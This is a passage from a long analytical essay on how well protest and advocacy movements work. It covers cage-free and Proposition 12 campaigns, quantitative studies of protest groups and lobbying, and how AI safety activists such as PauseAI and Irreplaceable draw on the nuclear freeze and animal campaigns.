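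A simplified example shows why they matter. Suppose a $1 million campaign wins pledges that cover 4 million hens, companies carry out 75% of them, and the same change would have happened ten years later without the campaign. The campaign then gains 4 million × 0.75 × 10 = 30 million hen-years, or 30 per dollar. If companies carry out only half of the pledges and the change would have come in five years anyway, the result falls to 10 per dollar. The number of years is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what would have happened without the campaign.

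Šimčikas made the estimate before most of the pledges were due. Companies have since kept their egg pledges fairly well, but any estimate based on companies keeping most of their chicken-meat pledges on time now looks too optimistic. Šimčikas's estimate also covers only direct effects, so it leaves out, for example, the possibility that a company campaign makes a later law easier to pass.

An animal counted as "affected" may still have a poor life. Cage-free hens can walk, perch and spread their wings, but they often live in crowded barns and can peck each other to death. A 2021 analysis of about 6,000 commercial flocks in 16 countries found that death rates in cage-free barns fell as farmers gained experience, and in recent years were no higher than in cages. Critics had previously pointed to higher death rates in cage-free flocks.

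### California and Massachusetts

A state ballot measure on farm animals becomes law if voters approve it, unlike the advisory nuclear freeze referendums, which the federal government could ignore. In November 2008, 63% of California voters approved Proposition 2, which required farms, starting in 2015, to give hens, pregnant pigs and veal calves enough room to turn around and stretch their limbs.

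The measure had two weaknesses. It did not mention cages, so some egg producers argued that bigger cages would satisfy it. It also applied only to farms in California, which would have left local farmers competing with cheaper eggs from elsewhere. In 2010 the state legislature fixed the second problem for eggs by applying the standards to all whole eggs sold in California. Farmers who have to meet a rule often want their competitors to meet it too, so California's egg farmers became unlikely allies of animal advocates.

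Later measures banned both confining animals and selling products from confined animals. Massachusetts voters passed one in 2016 with 78% of the vote. California followed in 2018 with Proposition 12, which won more than 7.5 million votes, or 63%, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*. Proposition 12 set exact space requirements, including 24 square feet for each breeding pig, and required cage-free housing for hens from 2022. It also banned the sale of pork, veal and eggs from farms that did not comply, wherever they were.

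The sales ban mattered most for pork. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, but almost all of it comes from other states. A ban on crates in California would have affected very few pigs. The ban on selling pork from crated pigs affected farms in Iowa and Minnesota, so pork producers went to court.

### The Supreme Court ruling

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the producers argued that California was regulating farms in other states. The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long read this as an implied limit on what states can do when Congress has not acted. The limit is strongest against laws that favour a state's own businesses, but the producers accepted that Proposition 12 treated Californian and out-of-state farms alike.

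The producers also argued that a state law should almost always fail if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected this because many ordinary state laws affect companies in other states. Their other argument was that the law's burden on interstate trade clearly outweighed its benefits to California. The court split on this argument and ruled against the producers five to four in May 2023.

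The five justices in the majority did not fully agree on their reasons. Some thought judges had no way to weigh a farmer's costs against voters' moral objection to cruelty, and some thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden on interstate trade. The four dissenters would have let the case continue. The ruling protected ballot measures from the courts, but Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, pointed out that Congress could still set a national rule.

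### The attempt to override state laws

Pork producers were already seeking a rule to stop states from imposing their confinement standards on meat producers in other states. Tobacco companies had used this kind of tactic, called preemption, when they kept losing in town councils. In 2025 Representative Ashley Hinson of Iowa introduced the Save Our Bacon Act, which would have established such a rule. *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill* explains that the act's supporters then put nearly identical wording into the farm bill, a large package of agricultural spending and rules. An unpopular provision is more likely to pass inside a bill that farmers badly want.

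The House passed its farm bill with the override in 2026, but the Senate Agriculture Committee's draft that June left it out. *Senate Ag Committee Farm Bill Spares Animal Welfare Law, for Now* (Bridges, 2026) reported that the reprieve might be temporary. The committee's bill failed in August, and AG Information Network of the West's *Senate committee rejects Prop 12 farm bill language* (2026) reported an 11 to 10 vote against the producers. In September the committee approved a bill without the override, while producers kept pressing for one. The final deal also left it out, as Humane World Action Fund's *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026) announced on 6 December and Farm Policy News' *Farm Bill Deal Reached* (2026) confirms.

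According to Humane World Action Fund, which lobbied against overriding the state laws, Congress has declined to do so five times since 2008. The group says that more than 5,300 farmers and producers opposed the override. *The Save Our Bacon Act Won't Save American Farms* (Pesek, 2026) describes how independent farmers also spoke out. A farmer who has spent money on crate-free barns can charge more in California only as long as Proposition 12 keeps cheaper pork out. America's clean-energy subsidies also created businesses with a stake in keeping them, but Republicans in Congress cut most of the subsidies anyway. The farm animal laws had an advantage because opponents needed to pass new legislation and some conservatives dislike federal interference with state law.

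### How the threat of a vote produced settlements

A ballot measure is expensive for both sides, and farm groups that expect to lose may prefer to bargain. The best-known example is Ohio, where farm groups tried to protect themselves in 2009 by persuading voters to create a state board, with many farmers on it, to set livestock standards. The Humane Society of the United States, now called Humane World for Animals, responded by collecting signatures for a measure in 2010 that would force the board to ban cages and crates.

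By the end of June the group had about 500,000 signatures, around 100,000 more than it needed. Hours before the deadline to submit them, Governor Ted Strickland announced a deal between the group and the state's main farm organisations. Ohio would stop issuing permits for new battery-cage farms, phase out crates for veal calves by 2017 and for pregnant pigs by 2025, and tighten its rules on dog breeding and cockfighting. In return, the group did not submit its signatures.

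Each side avoided the cost and risk of a campaign, but the animal group gave up a lot. Existing egg farms could keep their cages indefinitely, and Ohio was one of the largest egg-producing states. A win at the ballot might have removed those cages. The deal shows the value of a credible threat, and that both sides will take into account the chance that the threat would fail.

The same method nearly produced a national law. In 2011 the Humane Society was collecting signatures for ballot measures in Oregon and Washington when it reached an agreement with United Egg Producers, the industry's trade group. The Humane Society would drop both measures, and the two groups would ask Congress to require larger hen cages with perches and nests across the country, phased in over about 15 years. Pork and beef producers feared that a federal standard for hens would lead to one for their own animals, and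 they helped defeat the bill.

Some animal advocates had also opposed the bill, because it would have made cages permanent and overridden stricter state laws. They were probably right about eggs. Within five years of the agreement, McDonald's and Walmart had promised to go cage-free, and ten states now have laws that go further than the bill would have. Nobody in 2011 could have been sure this would happen, and hens would have gained some space sooner if the bill had passed.

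European campaigners have relied more on a promise from officials. After 1.4 million people signed a petition against cages, the European Commission said in 2021 that it would propose a ban, but it missed its own 2023 deadline. Harvey (2026) reports in *EU pushes ahead with plan to ban caged hen egg farming* that a ban on caged hens is now part of the EU's livestock strategy.

### Where larger demands failed

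Voters have been much less willing to close farms or slaughterhouses than to improve them:

| Vote | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 | Room for hens, pigs and calves to turn around | 63% |
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Ban on tight confinement and on sales | 78% |
| California, 2018 | Stricter space rules and ban on sales | 63% |
| Switzerland, 2022 | Ban on factory farming | 37% |
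| Denver, 2024 | Ban on slaughterhouses | 36% |
| Sonoma County, California, 2024 | Ban on large animal farms | 15% |

The Swiss proposal would have required all farms to meet organic standards within 25 years and applied the same standards to imports. Switzerland already had some of the world's strictest animal welfare laws, so opponents could argue that the ban would raise prices to solve a problem the country had mostly dealt with.

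Denver's measure would have closed one business, a lamb slaughterhouse with about 160 workers, many of whom campaigned against the measure. Sonoma County's proposed ban would have given around 20 farms three years to shrink or close, and local farmers could tell their neighbours that it threatened families they knew. Voters in Berkeley passed a similar ban the same day, but their city had no such farms, so no jobs there were at risk.

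The campaigns differed in their electorates and funding as well as in the size of their demands. Supporters of the Denver and Sonoma measures had far less money than their opponents, whereas the 2018 California campaign was well funded. But the gap of almost 50 points between Proposition 12 and the Sonoma vote is too large for advertising alone to explain. Californians who would pay a little more for bacon to spare pigs from crates were not willing to put nearby farms out of business.

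Supporters of the failed measures can reply that campaigners seldom aim to win the first vote. California's tobacco campaigners also lost twice before they won, but their losses were much narrower.

### Whether better farming entrenches farming

Some animal advocates oppose company pledges and welfare laws altogether. Gary Francione, a law professor and the best-known abolitionist, argued in *Rain Without Thunder* (1996) that the basic wrong is treating animals as property, which larger cages or even no cages would not change. He also thinks reforms reassure people who might otherwise stop eating animal products. When 17 animal groups signed a letter in 2005 expressing "appreciation and support" for the supermarket chain Whole Foods' plans for farm animal standards, abolitionists saw it as free advertising for meat.

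The simplest reply to abolitionists is that the hundreds of millions of hens alive now will not benefit from a vegan society that arrives in a century, if ever. Abolitionists also have not shown that their main alternative, persuading people to become vegan, works at any scale. The votes in Denver and Sonoma suggest that few people are ready for the laws abolitionists want.

Some evidence counts against the claim that reforms encourage people to eat more animal products. Welfare rules make those products more expensive. The economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk found that egg prices in California were about 22% higher during roughly the first two years of the rules that took effect in 2015, though the gap narrowed over time. Publicity about cruelty may also discourage people from buying animal products. Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk found in 2011 that more media coverage of animal welfare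 was followed by slightly lower demand for pork and poultry, and that people spent the money on other foods rather than beef. Both effects are small. Americans eat more chicken than they did when the pledge campaigns began, although consumption was already rising.

None of this tests Francione's longer-term worry that reform makes farming's future more secure. The defence of Proposition 12 gives that worry some support. A farmer who has paid for crate-free barns has a reason to protect the law, but an equally strong reason to fight a ban on pig farming, because new barns last for decades and the farmer will want to keep using them. Reformers can answer that the owners of the old barns also had an investment to protect, and they still lost in California.

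## What larger samples of movements show

The nuclear freeze, ACT UP and the cage-free campaigns are famous because each grew large or won something. Researchers seldom study campaigns that failed, so someone who knows only the famous ones will probably overestimate how often activism works.

Hindsight adds to the problem, because people tend to forget how uncertain a victory was. Some think the campaign's tactics were bound to succeed, and others think the change was coming anyway. If a government gives up a technology, observers may later assume it was never practical and forget that anyone campaigned against it.

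Activists and their opponents also have reasons to exaggerate a movement's power. Activists need members and donors to believe that protest works, and Just Stop Oil claimed a victory well beyond what the facts supported. A utility that blames protesters for a cancelled reactor does not have to explain its own overspending, and officials who call a movement dangerous can more easily justify tougher policing.

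Amenta and colleagues found signs of this bias in research on movements. They reviewed 45 articles from leading sociology journals, covering 54 movements or organisations, and 50 of the 54 had some positive effect on politics. But 24 of the 54 analyses concerned the three most prominent American movements: labour, black civil rights and feminism. Only 3 of those 24 (12.5%) found weak or no influence. Of the other 30, which still covered movements important enough to interest a sociologist, 13 (43%) found weak, no or negative influence.

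### Gamson's 53 groups

William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups avoided some of this bias by using a representative sample, so obscure groups had a chance of selection. Gamson wanted to test the idea that American politics was open to any group that organised and behaved moderately. Giugni summarises the main results:

- Groups with a single demand succeeded more often than groups with several.
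- Groups that offered their members personal benefits for taking part did better.
- Groups that used violence or other disruptive tactics did better, while groups that suffered violence did worse.
- Successful groups tended to be centralised, bureaucratic and free of factions.

The result on violence attracted the most attention, but it is only a correlation. A strong group that expects to win may be more willing to use force, so its strength could explain both the violence and the success. Critics also pointed out that the sample was small and contained many trade unions, and that one group's success could depend on another's.

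Gamson published the data, so other researchers could check the results. Giugni describes four reanalyses. Steedly and Foley (1979) used more advanced statistics and largely agreed with Gamson. In their analysis, the best predictor of a group's success was not trying to remove or replace its opponent. Alliances, unity, limited goals and a willingness to use sanctions also helped, in that order. Mirowsky and Ross (1981) concluded that a group's own beliefs, goals and organisation mattered more than outside support.

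Jack Goldstone (1980) disagreed with Gamson's central argument. In his reanalysis, organisation and tactics had no effect, and the timing of a group's success depended on national crises. Frey and colleagues (1992) ran the analysis on three versions of the data, one with Goldstone's corrections. They again found that groups did better if they were united and did not seek to displace their opponents. These two results are therefore more secure than the one on violence.

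Studies of strikes disagree about violence. Taft and Ross found that it almost always harmed American unions, and Snyder and Kelly found that violent strikes in Italy between 1878 and 1903 succeeded less often than peaceful ones. Shorter and Tilly found that violent strikes in France succeeded more often than peaceful ones.

### How often lobbying changes policy

Researchers who study lobbying have the same problem with famous cases. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) dealt with it by sampling the issues lobbyists worked on. They chose organisations from the reports that lobbyists must file by law, so the most active organisations were the most likely to be selected. They then asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. The resulting 98 issues ranged from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing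 homes.

The researchers conducted their interviews between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for four years. Policy was unchanged on almost 70% of the issues after two years and on about 60% after four. Where policy had changed after four years, significant changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. Lobbying continued for at least six years on 62 of the 98 issues.

Resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful lobbying efforts, according to the synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*. One reason is that a wealthy coalition tends to provoke another to oppose it. One side had far more resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. The side that wanted change had the advantage on 12 of these and got a change on five, hardly better than the average for all issues. The side defending existing policy had the advantage on the other seven and kept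 the policy on six.

Allies can also make up for a group's lack of money. In a dispute over generic AIDS drugs for Africa, ACT UP opposed the drug industry's main trade association. ACT UP had no lobbyists and made no campaign contributions, but many other citizen groups supported the same proposal, and the trade association had few allies. The industry's side still had more resources, but the gap between the two sides was much smaller than the gap between the two organisations.

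The president's position mattered far more than money. In the researchers' statistical model, defenders of an existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. Challengers had a 24% chance of winning some change in that time if the administration did not oppose them, and a 6% chance if it did. These figures may overstate the president's power, because presidents can choose fights they expect to win.

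Policy changed on 40% of the issues, but that is not the share of campaigns that caused a change. On 22 issues, rival groups wanted different changes, so they could not all have won, and some policies would have changed without any lobbying. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, nevertheless argues that 40% is an astonishing success rate in a city where it is hard to get anything done.

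Existing policy therefore has a large advantage. This advantage helped animal advocates when they defended state laws in Congress, but a campaign to stop something already legal has to overcome it.

### Sentience Institute's scores

Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how societies extend moral concern to more beings, compared its own five case studies with several by other researchers. The movements included antislavery, children's rights, Fair Trade and the campaigns against abortion and the death penalty. One author scored each movement's success in changing institutions, individual behaviour and public opinion, and in gaining acceptance from the institutions it targeted. The same author roughly estimated how each movement divided its resources among tactics. The final step was to calculate whether movements that ranked high on one score tended to rank high on another.

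Movements that spent more on education and changing attitudes tended to be more successful, and those that spent more on company campaigns tended to be less successful. The second result is only weak evidence against company campaigns. The antislavery movement scored well and spent little on company campaigns, but it wanted governments to abolish slavery, so companies were not its main target. Sentience Institute also found cases in which pressure on companies worked.

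The method has more general weaknesses. If a researcher tests 100 unrelated pairs of scores at the usual 5% threshold, about five will look significant by chance. With so few movements, changing one score can also alter a correlation. For example, the anti-abortion movement counted as one of the less successful, but the scores predate the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion.

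The comparison also suggests that movements do better if they win over respected professionals before they recruit the public. Members of Parliament led Britain's early antislavery committee, which later mobilised mass support. The American Anti-Slavery Society began with mass recruitment and grew quickly, but won little until it changed its approach. The order of tactics may have mattered, but slavery was also far more entrenched in the United States than in Britain.

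Sentience Institute found examples of laws that passed without public support, and weak evidence that heavy public attention can make a law harder to pass. It therefore advises animal advocates to approach decision-makers directly in some cases and to worry less about publicity.

### What scholars of protest believe

Many scholars of protest are more favourable to publicity and disruption. Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) surveyed 120 academics, mostly sociologists and political scientists. They rated the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor in a movement's success, above media coverage and ambitious goals. They rated the ability to mobilise and grow quickly in response to outside events as the most important organisational factor, and saw infighting and a lack of clear political objectives as the main internal threats.

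Respondents to Social Change Lab's survey differed on whether disruptive tactics work, depending on the issue. For causes with high public awareness and support, such as climate change, 69% thought the tactics were effective. Only 30% thought so for causes that are well known but unpopular, such as opposition to vaccines. For animal advocacy, which Social Change Lab considers low in both awareness and support, 48% thought disruption was at least somewhat effective and 42% thought it was at least somewhat ineffective.

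Most of the scholars thought disruption could help the climate movement, but 45% agreed that disruptive climate protests backfire, which the survey defined as having an overall negative consequence. Social Change Lab suggests that the scholars think some disruptive tactics work very well and others only do damage. They favoured protests against the institutions responsible for a harm.

For its *Expert survey on social movements and protest*, Social Change Lab invited about 100 academics whose work it rated highly or who edited leading journals, rather than a random sample. Just over half replied, and it asked them to pass the survey on to colleagues. People who spend their careers studying protest may think it matters more than other political scientists do. Their knowledge also comes largely from research on famous movements. When asked to name the most successful movements of the previous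 20 years, the scholars chose LGBTQ+ rights and Black Lives Matter.

Several participants objected to general questions. James Hamilton of the University of Georgia gave the same rating to all six intermediate goals in one question because any of them might matter, depending on the context. Pamela Oliver of the University of Wisconsin based her answers on a left-wing American group whose policies had substantial public support, because a stigmatised minority would face a different situation.

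### Harrison's estimates for technology protests

Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in AI protests, tried to put numbers on the counterfactual impact of protest. He looked for cases in which governments, companies or universities had held back a technology despite strong reasons to pursue it, and estimated how much protest had raised the chance of each outcome:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
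|---|---|
| British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment related to cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
| European halt to new approvals of genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Later nuclear arms treaties | 5–15 |
| Germany's nuclear exit, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a similar British project to SCoPEx | 10–30 |
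| National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme, late 1960s | 1–15 |

Harrison spent only a few hours on most of the cases, though he studied genetically modified crops in more depth. He based the estimates on his own judgment, not a statistical model. For example, he gave protest more credit for ending SCoPEx because its advisory committee halted a test flight about a month after environmental and Indigenous groups published a letter against it. He gave protest less credit for ending SPICE because the project's lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent.

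Harrison first defined the effect of protests as 100% minus the chance that the outcome would have happened without them. A reader objected that this treats the outcome as certain once people had protested. Suppose a ban has a 50% chance of passing without protests and a 60% chance with them, and it then passes. The protests raised the chance by 10 percentage points, but the formula gives 100 − 50 = 50. If the protests had instead caused a backlash and cut the chance to 40%, the ban might still have passed, and the formula would still give a 50-point increase.

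Harrison accepted the objection and redefined the effect as the chance of a ban with protests minus the chance without them. This difference differs from the chance that protests were decisive in a ban known to have passed. Suppose a ban has a 60% chance of passing with protests and a 50% chance without them, so the effect is 10 percentage points. In 100 versions of history with protests, the ban passes in 60. If protests never prevent a ban, it would have passed in 50 of those 60 anyway. Protests were decisive in the other 10, or about 17% of the 60.

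Some of Harrison's estimates fit the detailed histories better than others. It is reasonable to give the freeze movement more credit for Reagan's change of tone, though he never supported a freeze, than for the treaties, which also depended on Gorbachev. The figure for Britain looks too high for the net-zero law, because work towards it had begun before Extinction Rebellion's first big protest. Harrison also counted the earlier target dates that some local councils adopted, and the figure is more plausible for those.

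Nearly all of these cases ended in at least partial success for the protesters, which is enough to answer Harrison's original question of whether societies have ever said no to a powerful technology. But averaging the estimates would not give a new movement's chances of success, because the list omits most failed protests.

### Findings that recur

The most broadly supported finding is that political allies and circumstances matter. Baumgartner and colleagues found this in lobbying, while Goldstone pointed to national crises and Kolb to divisions among political leaders over nuclear power. In the articles that Amenta and colleagues reviewed, 47 of the 50 positive effects depended on something besides the movement itself, such as a favourable political alignment. These researchers used different data and methods, so they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

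Unity and clear, limited goals are also associated with success in Gamson's data, two of the reanalyses and the scholars' answers. These sources are less independent than they seem, because the reanalyses used Gamson's 53 groups and many of the scholars have presumably read his work. Infighting can also result from failure, since people who are losing have more to argue about. Limited goals need not be small. Large changes were more common than modest ones in the lobbying study, and Gamson's data count most clearly against trying to remove an opponent altogether.

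The findings on disruption are inconsistent. Gamson found that it helped, Goldstone found no effect, and the results of strike studies conflict. If disruption works better for popular causes, as the scholars think, that could explain some of these differences, but none of the studies with larger samples tested this directly.

The advice to recruit professionals first, the negative result for company campaigns, and Sentience Institute's warning about publicity all rest mainly on one author's reading of a few movements. The lobbying study does not support the warning about publicity, since Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no relationship between the attention an issue received and whether policy changed. Harrison's percentages are also one person's judgment, and another researcher could reasonably choose very different ranges from the same histories.

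## What AI safety advocates have taken from these movements

AI safety advocates usually cite one or two famous campaigns rather than large samples like Gamson's, and they tend to pick campaigns that used the tactics they already favour.

### Elmore's case for outside pressure

Holly Elmore, who later founded the American branch of PauseAI, came to AI from animal advocacy. In 2023 she argued that AI safety groups were using only half of the available tactics. While most people dismissed AI risk as science fiction, advocates could do little except persuade insiders in private. ChatGPT changed that, and by August 2023, 76% of American adults in one poll worried that machine intelligence could cause human extinction, and 82% wanted AI development to go slowly.

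Elmore cites the abolitionists, the National Woman's Party, the temperance movement and Mothers Against Drunk Driving as evidence that public campaigns can change laws. She admits that causation is hard to prove, but thinks the stakes justify advocacy that works only occasionally. All four examples won major legal changes, so they can't show how often such campaigns fail.

Several people had told Elmore they wanted to create "a Humane League for AI", modelled on the farm animal group, to persuade AI companies to adopt voluntary reforms. They thought this would work better than public protest. Elmore replied that The Humane League itself holds protests. Food companies also negotiate with it partly because they fear more radical groups such as Direct Action Everywhere, whose members might enter a farm at night, film the conditions and take animals away. A company can also be one group's partner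 while it is another's target. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to farmed meat, praised Tyson Foods for investing in a start-up while The Humane League was campaigning against Tyson.

This is a fair description of how campaigners won cage-free pledges, but it leaves out what the pledges cost companies. Companies have mostly kept their egg pledges, which cost most of them little, and have mostly fallen behind on their chicken meat pledges, which cost them far more. For an AI company, a pause would probably be more like the chicken meat pledges.

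PauseAI's British branch has tried a request that is easier to meet. Google DeepMind had not let the UK AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, more than 60 British politicians signed the group's open letter in August 2025, which accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. Some of the MPs who signed also spoke in a parliamentary debate that the group helped organise. Animal groups use the same method when a food company misses a deadline. Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the letter, though it might have done so anyway.

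Elmore also sees delay as a benefit. She points out that US federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete an environmental assessment under the law that opponents of the Calvert Cliffs reactor used in court. She reasons that a few years of paperwork would be very valuable if dangerous AI could arrive within five years.

### Lovely and the nuclear freeze

In *Freeze AI!*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) recommends the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s as a model for people who want to stop AI companies from replacing human workers, mainly because its demand was simple, ambitious and bilateral. Randall Forsberg, who proposed the freeze, believed that most people avoided campaigns against single weapons, which involved technical arguments and asked only one side to give something up.

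Lovely also admires the campaign's breadth. It began among left-wing peace activists but won support from retired admirals, labour unions and people who wanted a balanced budget, and its ballot measures covered about a third of the American electorate. The campaign is good evidence that a simple demand can become popular, but weaker evidence that it can become policy, since Congress kept funding new missiles.

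### What campaigners have copied

Irreplaceable, the group behind the walkout of 20 October 2026, borrowed the freeze campaign's slogan and some of its history. KQED reports that several climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded the group, which launched in August. On its walkout page, Irreplaceable recalled the million people in Central Park in 1982 and wrote, "They walked out in 1982. Now it's our turn". The 1982 march took place on a Saturday, so few of the marchers had to leave work or school. A weekday walkout is closer to the school strikes for climate.

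The number of partner groups grew from 18 to 22 in the days before the walkout. They included the Women's March, Public Citizen and Food & Water Watch. Only a few, such as Stop the AI Race, work mainly on AI. Some signs outside OpenAI's office were about water use by data centres. In Boston, speakers planned to discuss jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026).

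The two dozen people outside OpenAI were far fewer than the 750,000 or more who marched in 1982. But the freeze campaign had been growing for two years by then, while Irreplaceable was less than three months old. A fairer comparison would be with the summer of 1980, before the freeze had been on any ballot.

The group has also published a timetable, in Irreplaceable's *Our Plan*, that resembles the one Forsberg and George Sommaripa drew up for 1980 to 1984:

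| Year | Irreplaceable's plan | Closest step in the freeze campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Recruit people who are angry about AI | Local petitions and ballot measures, from 1980 |
| 2027 | Agree on federal demands with unions, consumer groups and others | National conference keeps to a single demand, 1981 |
| 2028 | Press every candidate to support "a say, a stake, and a slowdown" | Freeze Voter '84 campaigns against Reagan and loses |
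| 2029 | Push a new president and Congress to act within 100 days | House passes a non-binding resolution, 1983 |
| By January 2030 | Binding federal rules | None |

Irreplaceable's approach differs from Forsberg's in two important ways. Forsberg wrote a four-page demand and then built a coalition around it, while Irreplaceable is recruiting supporters first and will settle its detailed demands with its partners later. Its plan covers only American legislation and doesn't mention other countries. Forsberg's demand was bilateral because voters feared the Soviet Union would get ahead, and American voters might fear the same about China.

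Irreplaceable wants to make AI an election issue before it asks for a law, which may be an improvement on the nuclear freeze campaign. Truthout's *Reviving the nuclear disarmament movement* says that some politicians were too eager to adopt the freeze and took it to Congress before the public had fully mobilised. Irreplaceable also promises that members of Congress who side with the industry will face "hundreds of angry people at every town hall", a tactic Tea Party supporters used against Democrats in 2009.

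Another organisation, Guardrails Action, has already written to politicians ahead of the November elections to warn them of "active, mobilized opposition" if they do not commit to safety regulation, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026).

On 30 November the news site Semafor reported that a group seeking to freeze AI development was launching a new campaign. *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026) cites the story as evidence that opponents of AI have chosen the 1980s nuclear freeze movement as their guide.

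Elliot Callender, who began a hunger strike outside Anthropic in late November, is using a tactic that jailed members of the National Woman's Party, one of Elmore's examples, used in 1917. The government was holding the women, so it would have been responsible if they had died. Anthropic has no such responsibility for Callender, who must rely on publicity and on the consciences of people at the company. One person's fast doesn't show that the movement has adopted the tactic, and Pho sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates consider the danger and how open they are to drastic measures.

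### Whether a movement would look manufactured

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. One of his main examples is a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to remove from a bill that year. Leicht believes that senators saw genuine popular opposition to the ban, expressed by conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and that the ban's supporters had no good answer to it.

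Leicht explains why the opposition had to look genuine. A politician who sees 5,000 protesters doesn't need their votes, but may take them as a sign that many more voters feel the same way. A crowd that a donor paid to assemble isn't evidence of that. He adds that officials in the Trump administration already watched how AI safety donors spent their money. Once these officials learned that donors had built a movement, they might also dismiss people who had opposed AI without any encouragement.

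Critics could later point to Humans First, a conservative group chaired by the former Tea Party leader Amy Kremer, which the Miami Herald reports was spun out of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. A letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, attacks groups that survey the public to find the messages most likely to turn people against AI. It objects to this method but expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction.

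Movement advocates reply that votes count no matter who organised the voters. They can point to the Tea Party, which opponents called "astroturf", a fake grassroots movement. The study of rain on the day of its rallies found that the rallies increased the Republican vote. Leicht also leaves out how much planning went into the freeze campaign. Forsberg had a multi-year strategy, and the California campaign used consultants and polls to choose its wording. The House passed a freeze resolution six months after Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the movement.

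Leicht could answer that both movements expressed feelings that already existed. He thinks the same is true of AI and concludes that advocates can rely on existing public support without building a movement. But public support often achieves little unless someone organises it. The Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* cites a January 2026 poll in which 72% of respondents thought that removing the limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals would make the United States less secure. The same percentage supported the freeze in 1983 polls. The last treaty that set such limits still expired in February 2026.

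### Whether its founders could control it

Leicht also worries that a movement would drift away from safety. He thinks technical arguments about losing control of AI won't attract a crowd, so organisers will have to appeal to people worried about jobs, inequality or the environment, who may then take over the movement.

Useful safety policies also change as the technology changes. Leicht points out that a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Supporters often see a change of demand as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count road deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in extinction risk.

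Leicht's example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy. He says its supporters did not move on to another cause, and cites the weak results of the UK Independence Party (UKIP) after the referendum. He leaves out Reform UK, led by the former UKIP leader Nigel Farage, which won 14% of the vote in 2024 with a campaign that emphasised immigration. Many of the voters did move to another issue, which weakens Leicht's example but supports his broader warning about drift.

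AI campaigns already show signs of drift. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes an "America First AI Policy" platform from Humans First. Safety advocates commonly propose export controls on AI chips, but visa restrictions have much more to do with conservative politics than with AI safety. Irreplaceable's agenda is at least as broad, but that is not a sign of drift, because climate and labour organisers founded the group and AI safety advocates never controlled it.

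In reply to this kind of argument, Elmore says she expects AI to become a partisan issue whatever advocates do. But she thinks a diverse coalition would make the movement harder to pigeonhole, and a pause would help with many of the harms that worry the coalition's members. She also says the public only needs to communicate a law's purpose, while experts and legislators work out the details.

The second reply does not account for the freeze campaign's loss of control over its demand when opponents rewrote the details of the 1983 resolution. A movement that leaves drafting to others needs people who can tell when a bill no longer does what the movement wanted.

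ACT UP had its own experts, and it changed its position on placebo trials as its members learned more. Leicht thinks a popular movement can hardly do this. But ACT UP's experts eventually left to form a smaller group, which fits his proposal for narrow organisations that each represent a particular constituency instead. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that supported legislation against child sexual abuse material, and he suggests similar groups for workers and artists.

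### Whether it would damage expert advocates

Leicht expects the public to judge everyone in AI safety by the movement's worst behaviour, because few people know the field well enough to tell its organisations apart. He accepts that radical groups can benefit moderate ones when the public sees the two as clearly separate, but he doubts the public would see them that way in AI safety, where the same donors might fund both.

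Elmore had heard this worry many times by 2023. In her experience, radical vegans made it easier for more moderate animal advocates to get meetings with institutions. She also thinks one group's behaviour matters less as a cause grows and more people form their own opinions of it. Neither claim has much support from experiments, in which moderate groups gained a little or nothing from radical ones. Elmore doesn't discuss Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, whose covert attacks led police to arrest the organisers of its open wing.

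AI activist groups have made some effort to stay separate. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) explains that PauseAI does not allow direct action, so two people who met through the group and wanted to use civil resistance formed Stop AI. But a newspaper reader could easily confuse PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race, and opponents have an incentive to encourage the confusion.

### Whether the freeze is a good model

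Rothman, who writes for the conservative magazine National Review, objects to using the freeze as a model. He calls the people who have done so the most dogmatic opponents of AI, and quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Conservatives who share this view usually add that the freeze never happened and that Reagan's military build-up ended the Cold War.

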